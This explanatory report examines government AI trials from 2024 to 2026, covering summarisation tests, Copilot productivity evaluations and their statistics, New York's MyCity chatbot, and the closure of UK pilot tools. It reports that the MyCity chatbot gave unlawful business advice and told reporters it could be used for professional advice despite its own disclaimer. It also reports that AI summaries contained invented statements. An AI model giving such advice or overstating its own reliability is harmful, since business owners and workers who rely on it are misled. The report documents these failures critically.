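Britain's environment department, Defra, reached a much more favourable view of AI summaries. Its *Green summarisation* starts from earlier proofs of concept in which large language models wrote high-quality summaries. The team therefore turned to the energy these models use, and asked whether smaller models on local computers could summarise documents and meeting transcripts to a comparable standard. Defra's "high-quality" is hard to compare with ASIC's 47%, because an adequate summary of an internal meeting may need none of the things ASIC's assessors were looking for.

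A New Zealand project is closer to ASIC's task. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes work with three ministries, covering business, education and primary industries, to test three language models on responses to public consultations. Testing several models helps to distinguish one product's faults from the difficulty of the task. If only one model misses a submission's main point, the ministry can choose another, but if all three miss it, the prompt may be poor or the submission may depend on knowledge the models lack.

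A journalist at interest.co.nz made a much smaller comparison in 2024 by asking a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to summarise an article about the ASIC trial. The summary got most things right, but one sentence described Llama 2 as both Amazon Web Services' language model and Meta's. Someone who did not know which company made Llama 2 could easily have missed the mistake, which illustrates why an assessor needs to know the subject. One article is not enough to show how often the newer model makes mistakes.

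An evaluator comparing a current model with ASIC's staff would need new submissions, because the 2024 submissions and the report on the trial are public and may be in a newer model's training data. The evaluator could randomly assign each submission to staff working alone, a model working alone or staff correcting a model's draft, and record how long each summary took. Blind assessors would then score the summaries. Putting all the summaries in one format would make the assessors less likely to recognise the model's work by its style.

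An average score would still not be enough for more sensitive documents, such as records of an asylum interview or a probation officer's meeting with an offender. One wrong date in an otherwise excellent summary could make an asylum seeker's account look inconsistent. For these uses, an agency should count the summaries that contain a serious error as well as score their general quality.

Such a count needs a much larger sample than ASIC used. If assessors found no serious errors in five summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of five would contain no errors. If *p* is the error rate, the chance of finding no errors in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agency that wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of summaries contain a serious error would have to check about 300 and find none. It would also have to check them against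 the original documents or recordings, because assessors can't tell from a summary alone that a fact is missing.

### How the result became public

The Australian broadcaster ABC had reported on the trial by 10 March 2024, about three weeks after it ended. ASIC told reporters that the trial was an "ideal and low risk" way to test the technology, but the scores stayed unpublished for months.

The trial's results came out because the Senate happened to be looking into AI. It set up a committee on AI adoption on 26 March, more than five weeks after the trial had finished (Australian Government, 2026). ASIC described the trial in a short box in its May submission. It disclosed that the model had done worse on all criteria and had struggled with nuance and context, but left out the scores, the model's name and the incorrect statements in the summaries.

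At a hearing on 21 May, Senators David Shoebridge and David Pocock pressed for more, and ASIC agreed to hand over the report. The committee received it about six weeks later, on 5 July, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Answers to Questions on Notice*. The public could not read it until about 3 September, 200 days after the trial ended. Most of the remaining delay seems to have been on the committee's side, since its list places ASIC's answer among others that arrived at the end of August.

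Shoebridge praised the experiment but said agencies should routinely disclose such work without waiting for a senator to ask. He was right, and the ASIC case shows why a short official summary is a poor substitute for the full report. Longo's evidence and the May submission both gave the impression that the AI summaries were dull but harmless. The tool had also made things up, and other agencies considering the same kind of tool needed to know that.

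Publicity may discourage agencies from experimenting. ASIC ran a cheap, safe test, and newspapers around the world treated the result as an embarrassment. An official who saw this might prefer not to measure anything. But readers could also see from the report how small the test was and which model it had used, so they could correct the headlines. A single bad result would also attract less attention if agencies published their tests routinely.

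Australian government policy now requires agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but it does not clearly require them to publish trial results like these. ASIC's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, last updated in February 2026, lists broad categories of use, such as finding patterns in data and making recommendations to human decision-makers. It includes no test results, and ASIC keeps its register of individual uses internal. *Testing the applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2025), by the NSW Productivity and Equality Commission, a state body, gave a fuller account of ASIC's experiments in a case study published almost 16 months after the trial.

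## Trials of AI office assistants, 2024 to 2026

ASIC also took part in a much larger Australian trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches the files its user has permission to open. Britain ran a similar trial later in 2024. One British report estimated that Copilot saved 26 minutes per user per day, while another found no robust evidence of higher productivity. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the evaluators asked different questions and did not measure how much work their offices got done.

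### The Australian trial

The Australian government tried Copilot from January to June 2024. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations*, part of the official evaluation, 56 agencies shared about 5,765 licences. GovTech Review's *DTA releases report into whole-of-government trial of GenAI* (2024) gives higher figures of over 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies, perhaps because some agencies ran their own evaluations instead of joining the central one.

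The evaluators heard from more than 2,000 participants, who had volunteered and were not representative of the public service. IT staff made up 22% of respondents to the final survey but 5% of the public service. Service delivery staff made up 4% of respondents but more than 25% of the public service.

In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights*, 69% of respondents agreed that Copilot had made them faster and 61% that it had improved their work. About 40% said they could spend more time on higher-value tasks. Respondents estimated that it saved them about an hour a day on summarising information, an hour on first drafts and three-quarters of an hour on searching.

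The agency called these estimates a likely upper bound because they assume that staff do each task every day. The averages for the nine surveyed tasks add up to about 6.3 hours, most of a working day, so they cannot all be right for a typical user.

Staff also used Copilot less often than such savings would suggest. Only one in three participants used it daily, and iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports that the rest used it a few times a week or less. Someone who saves an hour on two days a week saves an average of 24 minutes per working day. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that only 22% of participants said they used it at least four or five times a week. Almost two-thirds of Treasury users found it suitable for basic administrative work, but it was of limited use for more complex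 tasks.

Checking and editing Copilot's output took up some of the time it saved. Users almost always had to edit what Copilot wrote, and some read entire documents looking for invented statements. In the industry department's survey, 60% of respondents said they had to make a moderate to significant number of edits. Depending on the task, between 3% and 7% of respondents to the main survey said Copilot had made the work slower.

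### Where the 26 minutes came from

The British trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and gave licences to 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) explains how the evaluators arrived at the headline figure:

1. Near the end of the trial, they sent users a survey, and 7,115 people answered.
2. Respondents estimated how much time they saved on an average day. They chose from ranges that began at "none or less than 5 minutes" and ended at "more than an hour".
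3. The evaluators replaced each range with its midpoint. If one range was 15 to 30 minutes, for instance, everyone who chose it counted as saving 22.5 minutes.
4. They counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, then took the average of all the answers.

Counting the top range as 60 minutes was cautious, since some people in that range may have saved two hours. But only about 36% of licence holders answered the survey, and they were probably keener than the rest. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. This comparison is approximate because the two figures cover different periods.

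If the people who did not answer saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 falls to about 9 minutes. If 80% of licence holders used Copilot and saved as much as the respondents who used it, the average is about 21 minutes. Both figures still depend on people estimating their own savings correctly.

The trial also had no formal comparison group. The Government Digital Service acknowledged that the savings were self-reported and that it could not identify how people had spent the time they saved.

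Microsoft was less careful with the figure. Its *AI Data Drop* equated the savings with giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back, every year. Multiplying 13 days by all 20,000 licences and dividing by 230 working days gives roughly that number, so Microsoft seems to have credited the full saving to everyone who had a licence, including those who hardly used it.

### What 26 minutes a day is worth

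An official who saves 26 minutes a day over 225 working days saves 97.5 hours, or 13 days of 7.5 hours each, which matches the government's own figure. But the official gains this time in small pieces, and the public benefits only if the official uses it for something worthwhile.

If 30 caseworkers each save 26 minutes a day, they save 13 hours in total, and the office could process six more claims a day at two hours each. But if most claims are waiting for documents from the applicants, the caseworkers may have nothing more to process, and nobody gets paid sooner. They might instead check letters more carefully or go home on time, which can be good for the office but wouldn't increase the number of claims it completes.

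A small time saving could still justify the cost. Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial* reports that the Australian trial cost more than $1.2 million, or roughly $160 to $210 per licence for six months, depending on which count of licences is right. If an hour of an official's time costs $60 (an invented figure), $210 pays for three and a half hours. An official could cover that by putting less than two extra minutes a day to good use, though this calculation leaves out time spent on training and support.

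### Diaries and timed tasks at one department

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 British organisations, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely. According to its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), about 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. In November 2024 the department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 300 people returned usable diaries.

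For every task, they wrote down how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. The evaluators then adjusted the savings. If *w* is the time taken with Copilot and *e* is the estimated time without it, the saving is

- *e* − *w*, if the person used the result and would have done the task anyway;
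- −*w*, if the person did not use the result or did the task only because they had Copilot.

For example, if an official spends half an hour using Copilot to make a picture they would not otherwise have made, Copilot has added half an hour to their work. But if the picture would have taken two hours by hand, a simple survey would count a saving of an hour and a half.

This adjustment changed the results a great deal:

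| Task | Average hours saved, unadjusted | Average hours saved, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
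| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The total for the week comes from multiplying the average for each task, including the less common ones, by the number of times people recorded that task. The saving was about 56 minutes a day per diary before the adjustment and 24 minutes after it, excluding spelling and grammar checks, which have no unadjusted figure.

The adjusted saving is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, which suggests that Copilot did not do unusually badly at this department. The match is partly a coincidence, because the larger survey made no such adjustment. The adjustment may also be too harsh, since it leaves out the value of useful extra work, such as a summary that an official would not otherwise have had time to write.

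The department also gave fictional work tasks to six staff with Copilot and five without. One researcher timed them, and another scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes taken, with / without Copilot | Accuracy, with / without | Quality, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
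| Analysing a spreadsheet | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and better than the others, but their spreadsheet work was slower and worse. They finished the PowerPoint slide almost eight minutes sooner, but with far more mistakes. The slide presented the results of the spreadsheet task, so spreadsheet mistakes may have carried over into it. A survey about time would have counted the eight minutes as a benefit, even if a colleague later had to redo the slide.

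These results are weak evidence because each task had only five or six participants. Even if Copilot made no difference, with three people in each group, all three Copilot users would do worse than everyone in the other group about once in 20 tries. With groups of three and two, this would happen once in ten tries. The department compared accuracy, quality and speed on four tasks, so it had many chances of getting a striking result by luck.

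In their diaries, participants estimated that Copilot saved them more than half an hour on data analysis, but people in the timed sessions were more than four minutes slower with it. Eleven participants are too few to show which result is closer to the truth. The department went too far in concluding that the timed sessions broadly confirmed the diaries and that biased reporting had only a small effect.

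In the evaluation, 22% of respondents had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, 43% had not, and most of the others were unsure or gave no answer. The 22% is not an error rate, because someone who saw one invented statement in three months counts the same as someone who saw fifty, and false statements that nobody noticed are not counted.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. It interviewed or emailed six colleagues without licences, and they had not noticed any improvement either. But measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it. It is therefore unclear whether productivity rose, and the result should not count as evidence that Copilot failed.

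### Two attempts at a fairer comparison

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 licence holders with those of 2,535 staff without one. Both groups reported how long they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The analysts planned their tests before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

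The analysts estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, but this figure depends heavily on their choice to adjust for people's interest in AI. With no adjustment for differences between the two groups, the estimate was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar characteristics raised it to only 11 or 12 minutes, and adding interest in AI raised it to 19.

The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's benefit. This is possible, but the department asked users how interested they had been only after they had used Copilot for months, and a good experience could have led them to remember being keener than they were. The lower estimate of 10 to 12 minutes is therefore also defensible.

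The meaning of the 19-minute figure is also unclear. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that staff saved 19 minutes a day, which most readers would take as the total. But the department also published estimates for eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching. These average 19 minutes and total 155, so the headline figure seems to be the average saving per task. A total saving of more than two and a half hours a day is hard to believe, especially since only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour. People may not do all eight tasks on the same day, or the estimates for individual tasks may be too high.

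To avoid relying on volunteers, HMRC, the British tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants reported saving 2% to 3% of their working week, or about an hour. HMRC adjusted this figure because some people used Copilot much more than others and keen users may have been more likely to respond, but it still relies on participants' own estimates. An hour a week is about 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure.

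HMRC nevertheless decided to buy many more licences. It began with 32,000 and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot that projected savings of two million hours a year (Horton, 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). If that projection covers all 50,000 licences, each would save 40 hours a year, or roughly 11 minutes a day. An agency can therefore think the tool is worth having even if it expects modest savings.

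### Why the designs give different answers

| Trial | Who received licences | How evaluators estimated time saved | Comparison with other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government | Staff who put themselves forward | Survey | None |
| British cross-government | Staff in 12 organisations | Survey near the end | None |
| Business and Trade | About 70% volunteers, 30% random | One-week diaries and timed tasks | Five people in the timed tasks |
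| Work and Pensions | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues | Two surveys | 2,535 staff without licences |
| HMRC | Random sample | Participants' reports, adjusted for uneven use | Interviews or surveys of non-users about barriers |

Volunteers are an obvious source of bias. The Department for Business and Trade found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and staff it had chosen at random, but about 35% of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with 18% of the randomly chosen staff. Those who replied in the second group may have been the ones who had come to like Copilot.

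People also have to remember how long a task took and estimate how long it would have taken without the assistant. The diaries made remembering easier because staff recorded tasks during the same week. The cross-government survey asked for the average time saved per day, towards the end of a three-month trial. A respondent who saved an hour twice a week might reasonably have answered "an hour" or "24 minutes", depending on how they read the question.

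A user's estimate may also leave out the time other people spend. Suppose an official who would take an hour to write a two-page briefing uses Copilot to produce four pages in half an hour. The official saves 30 minutes, but if five colleagues each need ten extra minutes to read the longer version, the office loses 20 minutes overall. The estimate may also miss the time a manager spends correcting a draft that its writer did not check.

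HMRC has shown that random allocation is practical on a large scale, and an agency could combine it with counts of how many cases each team finishes and how many it has to correct. This would work best for staff whose work can be counted, such as caseworkers. But the trial at the Department for Work and Pensions excluded frontline staff and covered only central offices, where the daily output of a policy adviser, for example, is much harder to define.

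### What the Australian parliament heard

An Australian parliamentary committee examined the trial as part of a wider inquiry into AI in government. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* records that the Digital Transformation Agency described the main result as a "perceived improvement" in efficiency and quality. The agency also told the committee that its report did not endorse adopting Copilot, and that each agency would have to decide whether the product was worth the money. Many readers would draw a less cautious conclusion from the survey results.

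The national auditor's submission to the inquiry listed general risks of new technology, including bias, poor transparency and breaches of privacy. Some of these risks affect Copilot's cost, though they don't show whether it saves time. Copilot can search everything its user has permission to open. If an office has accidentally left a personnel file open to all staff, Copilot could bring it up in response to an innocent question. The Australian evaluation warned that AI could magnify existing weaknesses of this kind, so an agency may need to correct years of file permissions before it can use the tool safely.

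Of 40 public bodies that answered the committee's questions, 24 said they used generative AI. The main public service union said there was no clear picture of AI use across the whole service. In its 2024 survey, only 12% of respondents said they used AI to help with their work.

### The case for Copilot

Defenders of Copilot argue that these trials tested an early product on people who were still learning to use it. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*, Puthucode, who runs Microsoft's public sector business in Australia and New Zealand, emphasises how quickly the technology was changing and how much training mattered. Puthucode has an obvious interest, but the evaluations support both points. Australian agencies used different versions because Microsoft kept releasing new ones. Among participants who received at least three forms of training,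 75% felt confident using Copilot, compared with 47% of those who received one.

In the British diaries, too, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it. Formal training made little difference unless people had done at least five hours, and even then the evidence was weak. Training may have helped, but people who already liked Copilot may also have chosen to spend more time learning about it. HMRC now requires staff to complete a 90-minute course before it activates their licences.

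The benefits for disabled staff may be a better reason to buy some licences than an average time saving. One official with a hearing disability had needed to concentrate intensely through every meeting. With Copilot, the official could take a sip of water without fear of missing something important. An official with dyslexia felt more confident about writing reports. When the Department for Business and Trade took the licences away, users with disabilities seemed to find it harder than others to go back to their old way of working.

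The department's statistics on whether Copilot helps disabled staff are less convincing than the interviews. It tested seven overlapping groups of people with health conditions or disabilities on two questions, satisfaction and willingness to recommend Copilot. At the loose threshold it used, one or two of the 14 tests would look significant by chance, and three did. The timed tasks provide no evidence on this either, because the department excluded people whose health conditions affected their daily work. An evaluation of Copilot as an aid for disabled staff would need to recruit those people and compare Copilot with the assistive software they already have.

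Like ASIC's scores, these results are old. The Department for Work and Pensions published its evaluation ten months after its trial ended, and Copilot's poor spreadsheet scores from early 2025 may no longer hold. An agency could check by repeating the department's timed tasks, which take about an hour per person, with a current version of Copilot and a few dozen people in each group instead of two or three.

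## Pilots closed by governments, 2024 to 2026

Governments published long evaluations of Copilot but explained much less when they closed smaller AI tools in the same period. New York City shut down a business chatbot that had given unlawful advice, and British departments dropped at least ten tools. Officials called one of these tools unusable and others successful, but they usually did not publish enough for anyone else to check these claims.

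### MyCity's advice to businesses

New York launched the chatbot in September 2023 to answer questions about owning and running a business. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. The city built it as part of MyCity, a portal where residents would eventually be able to apply for all city services and benefits.

In March 2024, reporters from the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY asked New York City's AI chatbot questions that a shop owner or landlord might ask. It answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. New York law forbids all three, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

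These examples show that the chatbot could give harmful advice, but not how often it did. Its answers to the same question also varied. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a lawyer who asked whether tenants can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and was told no. The reporters then asked the same question twice and got answers very different from the one the lawyer received. Asking each question once is a weak test. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, a tester has a 20% chance of seeing the error by asking once and an 89% chance by asking ten times.

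Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* days after the first story. Adams promised to fix the problems, and his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that had many errors at first and later improved. A spokesperson for the city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers.

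The comparison with MapQuest is not very reassuring, because a driver with a bad map soon notices that the road is missing, while an employer who follows the chatbot's advice and takes workers' tips may not realize the advice was wrong until a worker complains.

The city also added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when the reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice. The warning made the chatbot much less useful for its intended purpose, which was to let business owners check the rules.

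### How accurate was it by 2025?

The city later improved some answers and seems to have restricted the questions the chatbot would answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) mostly gives examples of refusals and inconsistent answers, rather than the unlawful advice reporters had found earlier. The chatbot refused a question about business rubbish, then answered the same question in detail. It could not help with a question about summer camps for a five-year-old until the auditors put the words in a more standard order, so people with limited English might get worse service.

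The technology office's staff had found that the chatbot did not answer 23 of the 48 questions they reviewed, all of which it should have answered. This share is high, but staff may have picked the 48 because they looked like problems.

The auditors and the technology office disagreed most about user feedback. In July and August 2025 people asked more than 2,200 questions and gave 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, while the office said that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures probably come from the same 50 ratings, because 50 is 71% of 70 and about 2.3% of 2,200. Neither is a good estimate of how many people got a useful answer. The office's figure would measure dissatisfaction only if everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. The auditors' figure is based on the 3% who gave one, and annoyed users may be more likely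 to do so.

The office also claimed accuracy of over 95%. The auditors objected that it had calculated this from the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions people asked. Based on the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 would have been between 84.8% and 92.7%. At about 1,100 questions a month, roughly 80 to 170 a month would not have received an accurate answer. The office's figure also left out answers that its own staff had marked as having room for improvement.

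An independent grader could have settled much of this by checking a random sample of a few hundred answers against the law and the city's web pages. The auditors recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws. The office replied that it already did such testing, but as evidence it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The office had no plans to move the chatbot out of its trial (beta) phase.

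### Why New York closed it

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and announced that month that he would close the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a message saying the beta test had ended. The chatbot had run for about 28 months, including 22 after the reporters published their tests.

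The evidence supports the complaint about quality. Even if nine in ten answers were right, a business owner could not tell which one was wrong and would have to check them all.

The financial reason for closing the chatbot is weaker. Mamdani presented the closure as one of several savings towards a $12 billion budget gap, but half a million dollars is only one part in 24,000 of that gap, and he acknowledged that the closure could not fill it. Closing the chatbot saves only its running cost, which was unclear, according to The Markup. The city had reportedly already spent nearly $600,000 on building its foundations. The chatbot was also a small part of MyCity, a disappointing project that had cost more than $100 million by October 2025.

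A mayoral spokesperson said that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the newspaper reports and suggested closing the chatbot to save money. None of the city's routine checks had ended it. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the city has kept other AI tools and is expanding some, such as sensors that analyse street traffic. City officials did not answer when asked whether they had found any other use of AI inappropriate. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to assess such tools and take complaints, was due by June 2026. The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees there, but in July there was no sign that the office existed.

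### Prototypes dropped by the Department for Work and Pensions

In January 2025 The Guardian revealed, from freedom of information requests, that the British benefits department had dropped at least six AI prototypes. Two months earlier, the department had held up two of them, A-cubed and Aigent, as examples of AI's potential. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reports that A-cubed gave work coaches, the jobcentre staff who help people find work, quick access to advice. Aigent summarised the evidence in claims for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, so that staff could include it in decision letters.

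A government spokesperson replied that proofs of concept are "deliberately short", that not all of them are meant to last, and that what officials learn can be useful later. This is a reasonable defence of closing prototypes in general, but it does not explain why the department dropped these two. The summaries may have been inaccurate, or the tools may have been good but too expensive to connect to the department's old systems.

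The department does not appear to have published test results for either tool, or said how many staff tried them, what they cost or why it dropped them. Aigent's results would be particularly useful to other agencies that want to build something similar, because a disabled person may lose a benefit if a summary leaves out one consultant's letter. Those agencies need to know whether Aigent made such mistakes and whether staff caught them.

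The department kept a third tool it had praised, Whitemail, which scans letters from the public to find vulnerable people who need help quickly. In an internal data protection assessment, the department concluded that the people whose letters are scanned "do not need to know". The charity Turn2us objected because such letters can contain medical and financial details. The department was therefore secretive about a tool it used daily, as well as those it had dropped.

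### The closure of Redbox, Parlex, Caddy and Medguard

In 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) disclosed that it had closed four more tools. The minister for digital government, Ian Murray, explained the decision in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) summarises the letter and describes the tools:

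- Redbox summarised documents and helped civil servants to prepare briefings.
- Parlex searched and analysed decades of parliamentary debates.
- Caddy was a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice.
- Medguard supported pharmacists.

Murray wrote that the pilots had shown how AI can improve efficiency at work, and that "several" were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". Closing them would free staff to work on areas such as social housing and education. The department would share its findings through an online AI Knowledge Hub. It would also keep two tools: Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations.

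This explanation is most convincing for Redbox. Thousands of officials used it at its peak, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. But it did much the same work as Copilot, which many departments were buying anyway. A government that maintains its own version of a common product has to keep paying developers to catch up with the market.

Replacement is a less convincing explanation for closing Caddy and Medguard. An office assistant does not obviously replace a tool for pharmacists, who would need evidence that its advice about medicines is safe. Murray referred to "several" without specifying which of the four pilots had a replacement, and the published account of the letter gave no figures for his claim about efficiency. The cross-government Copilot evaluation had relied on users' own estimates of time saved, and it is unclear whether these pilots had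 better evidence.

The Department for Business and Trade disagreed, in effect, that general products had made Redbox unnecessary. It got Redbox running in a month in 2024, with shared code and seconded staff, then developed its own version. It kept that version, now called DBT Assist, when the original developers retired their code in December 2025. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) argue that the most valuable government tools are specialised. Theirs include a checker for ministerial submissions and a search tool for information about companies.

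Their main evidence for the submissions checker is praise from a policy adviser, so it is too early to say they are right. But the central team's work was not wasted, since another department could reuse the code. The developers also published five lessons from Redbox in October 2025, while the Department for Work and Pensions did not do the same for A-cubed or Aigent.

### What the AI Exemplars review found

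In June 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) reviewed the AI Exemplars, the prime minister's set of pilot projects, which had been slow to expand beyond the trial stage. Teams kept meeting the same obstacles:

- They found it difficult to show early on that a tool was worth having.
- Procurement rules and contracts held them back.
- Their data was not ready.
- Several departments did similar work at the same time without building on each other's efforts.

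The review mostly cites usage figures as evidence of success. For example, AI tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, which shows that staff used them but not whether the summaries were accurate. GDS named several successes but no project that had stopped, so other departments cannot use the review to learn which ideas to avoid.

In a written question in December 2025, a member of parliament asked the technology secretary which departmental pilots had succeeded or failed, and whether she would publish case studies that charities, small businesses and public bodies could use.

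GDS concluded that the government should run fewer, larger projects, including a national AI tutoring programme. That should reduce duplication and let one team solve a procurement or data problem for everybody. But each failure would cost more, and a national programme is much harder to close than a small pilot.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Three studies have looked more systematically at why projects were abandoned. They found their cases by different methods, and one used two separate samples.

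| Study | Sample | Method | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redden and colleagues | 61 public systems that governments had cancelled, paused or banned | Keyword searches and tips from experts, then 12 case studies with 23 interviews | Doubts about effectiveness (31), civil society criticism (26), critical media coverage (24), legal action (19) |
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 public and private systems that critics wanted to end, 24 of them abandoned | Timelines of events from public documents | Public pressure, independent audits and legal action (not counted) |
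| Chappidi and Singh, incident database | 91 abandoned systems | Classification of published reports | Ethical concerns (81), outside feedback (about half), legal concerns (about 40%) |
| Chappidi and Singh, survey | 17 cases from 28 practitioners | Anonymous questionnaire | Development problems (14), organisational problems (9), lack of resources (9) |

Redden and colleagues recorded an average of about 2.4 causes for each cancelled system. For example, a newspaper might report that a tool was inaccurate, a charity might then protest, and the agency might cite the tool's ineffectiveness when cancelling it.

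The figures on resources are another sign that public records miss many projects that end quietly. Lack of resources played a part in only 4 of the 91 cases from the incident database, but in more than half of the survey cases. Only 9 of the 61 systems that Redden and colleagues studied ended after a pilot or test.

The British closures have more in common with the survey cases than with the public scandals. In three survey cases, the organisation had realised that getting a tool from outside was cheaper or easier, which is close to Murray's explanation for Redbox. Most respondents reported having no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. This may help explain why teams sometimes discover a basic problem, such as unsuitable data, only after building the model.

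MyCity is closer to the campaigns studied by Johnson and colleagues, who divide a typical campaign into six phases. Critics discover the system or its harm, investigate it, publicize their findings and argue with the system's owner, who then makes a decision and winds the system down. The researchers found that systems ended sooner if the public used them directly, outsiders could test them, the press covered the criticism, and few other systems depended on them. MyCity met all four conditions but still ran for almost two years after the reporters' tests. These conditions make a closure easier, but the owner still has to want it, and Adams had publicly promised that the chatbot would become the best in the world.

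The same research is a reason for caution about GDS's plan for larger projects. When courts ended the use of algorithms that assessed people for care, officials had to scramble to create a new process and train human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget in advance for working without the system.

Official reasons can also be incomplete. Few of the organisations in Johnson and colleagues' study published an explanation, and those that did mostly mentioned harm. Chappidi and Singh describe Alpaca, a Stanford University language model that critics accused of spreading misinformation, but the university spokesperson who explained its removal mentioned only the cost. A closure that officials attribute to money or better products may therefore have other causes, and only the test results can show whether the tool worked.

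### Healthy experiments or repeated mistakes?

The British government defends closing pilots on the grounds that small experiments should often end. The press release *Government to take a ‘test and learn’ approach with spending on AI* sets out a plan to test ideas on small budgets and put more money into those that succeed. Under this plan, a department that never closed a pilot would probably be choosing only safe ideas or continuing bad ones. New York did the latter with its chatbot, and closing it in April 2024 would have spared people 22 months of unreliable advice.

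Critics of silent closures can accept all of this and still object that an experiment helps only the people who know its result. If a department drops a tool and its team moves to other work, the next department may pay to learn the same thing. Redden and colleagues recommend that any agency introducing an automated system explain publicly how it has dealt with earlier failures of similar systems, which it can't do if the earlier agency never disclosed them.

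Unreported failures also make the published record too optimistic. Suppose 20 departments test a tool that makes no difference, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one sees an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one department announces an improvement and the other 19 publish nothing, the record will show one success and no failures.

There is still little evidence that silent closures have caused repeated failures. GDS found duplicated work, but departments that know about each other's projects might still duplicate work because they have separate budgets or believe their needs are unusual. No one has published a case such as a second department rebuilding Aigent and running into the same fault. Such a case would be hard to find because both results would be unpublished.

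Publishing takes a team time, though a two-page report would take little compared with even one more failed prototype. Some details could also expose a security weakness or a supplier's confidential prices. Results about a particular model soon go out of date, but problems with data and contracts last much longer, and GDS found that these were among the main obstacles.

On balance, the British government is right to close pilots, but its argument that others can learn from them holds only if it publishes what happened. The AI Knowledge Hub could meet much of this need if its entries include bad results, but the closures so far do not show that they will.

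### What a closure report should contain

A useful closure report would let an official in another agency decide whether to try the same thing. It would need to cover:

- **Purpose and use.** What the tool did, which model it used, when it ran, how many people had access and how many used it regularly.
- **Test results.** The measure, the sample and the comparison with existing work, including any figures that were disappointing. MyCity's two figures for negative feedback show why the report should give the raw counts as well as percentages.
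- **Serious errors.** What went wrong, how staff found out and whether anyone suffered as a result.
- **Full cost.** The money spent on staff, suppliers and running the tool, separated from the amount that closing it will save.
- **The reason for closing.** Who made the decision and on what evidence. If a commercial product has replaced the tool, the report should name the product and say whether anyone compared the two.
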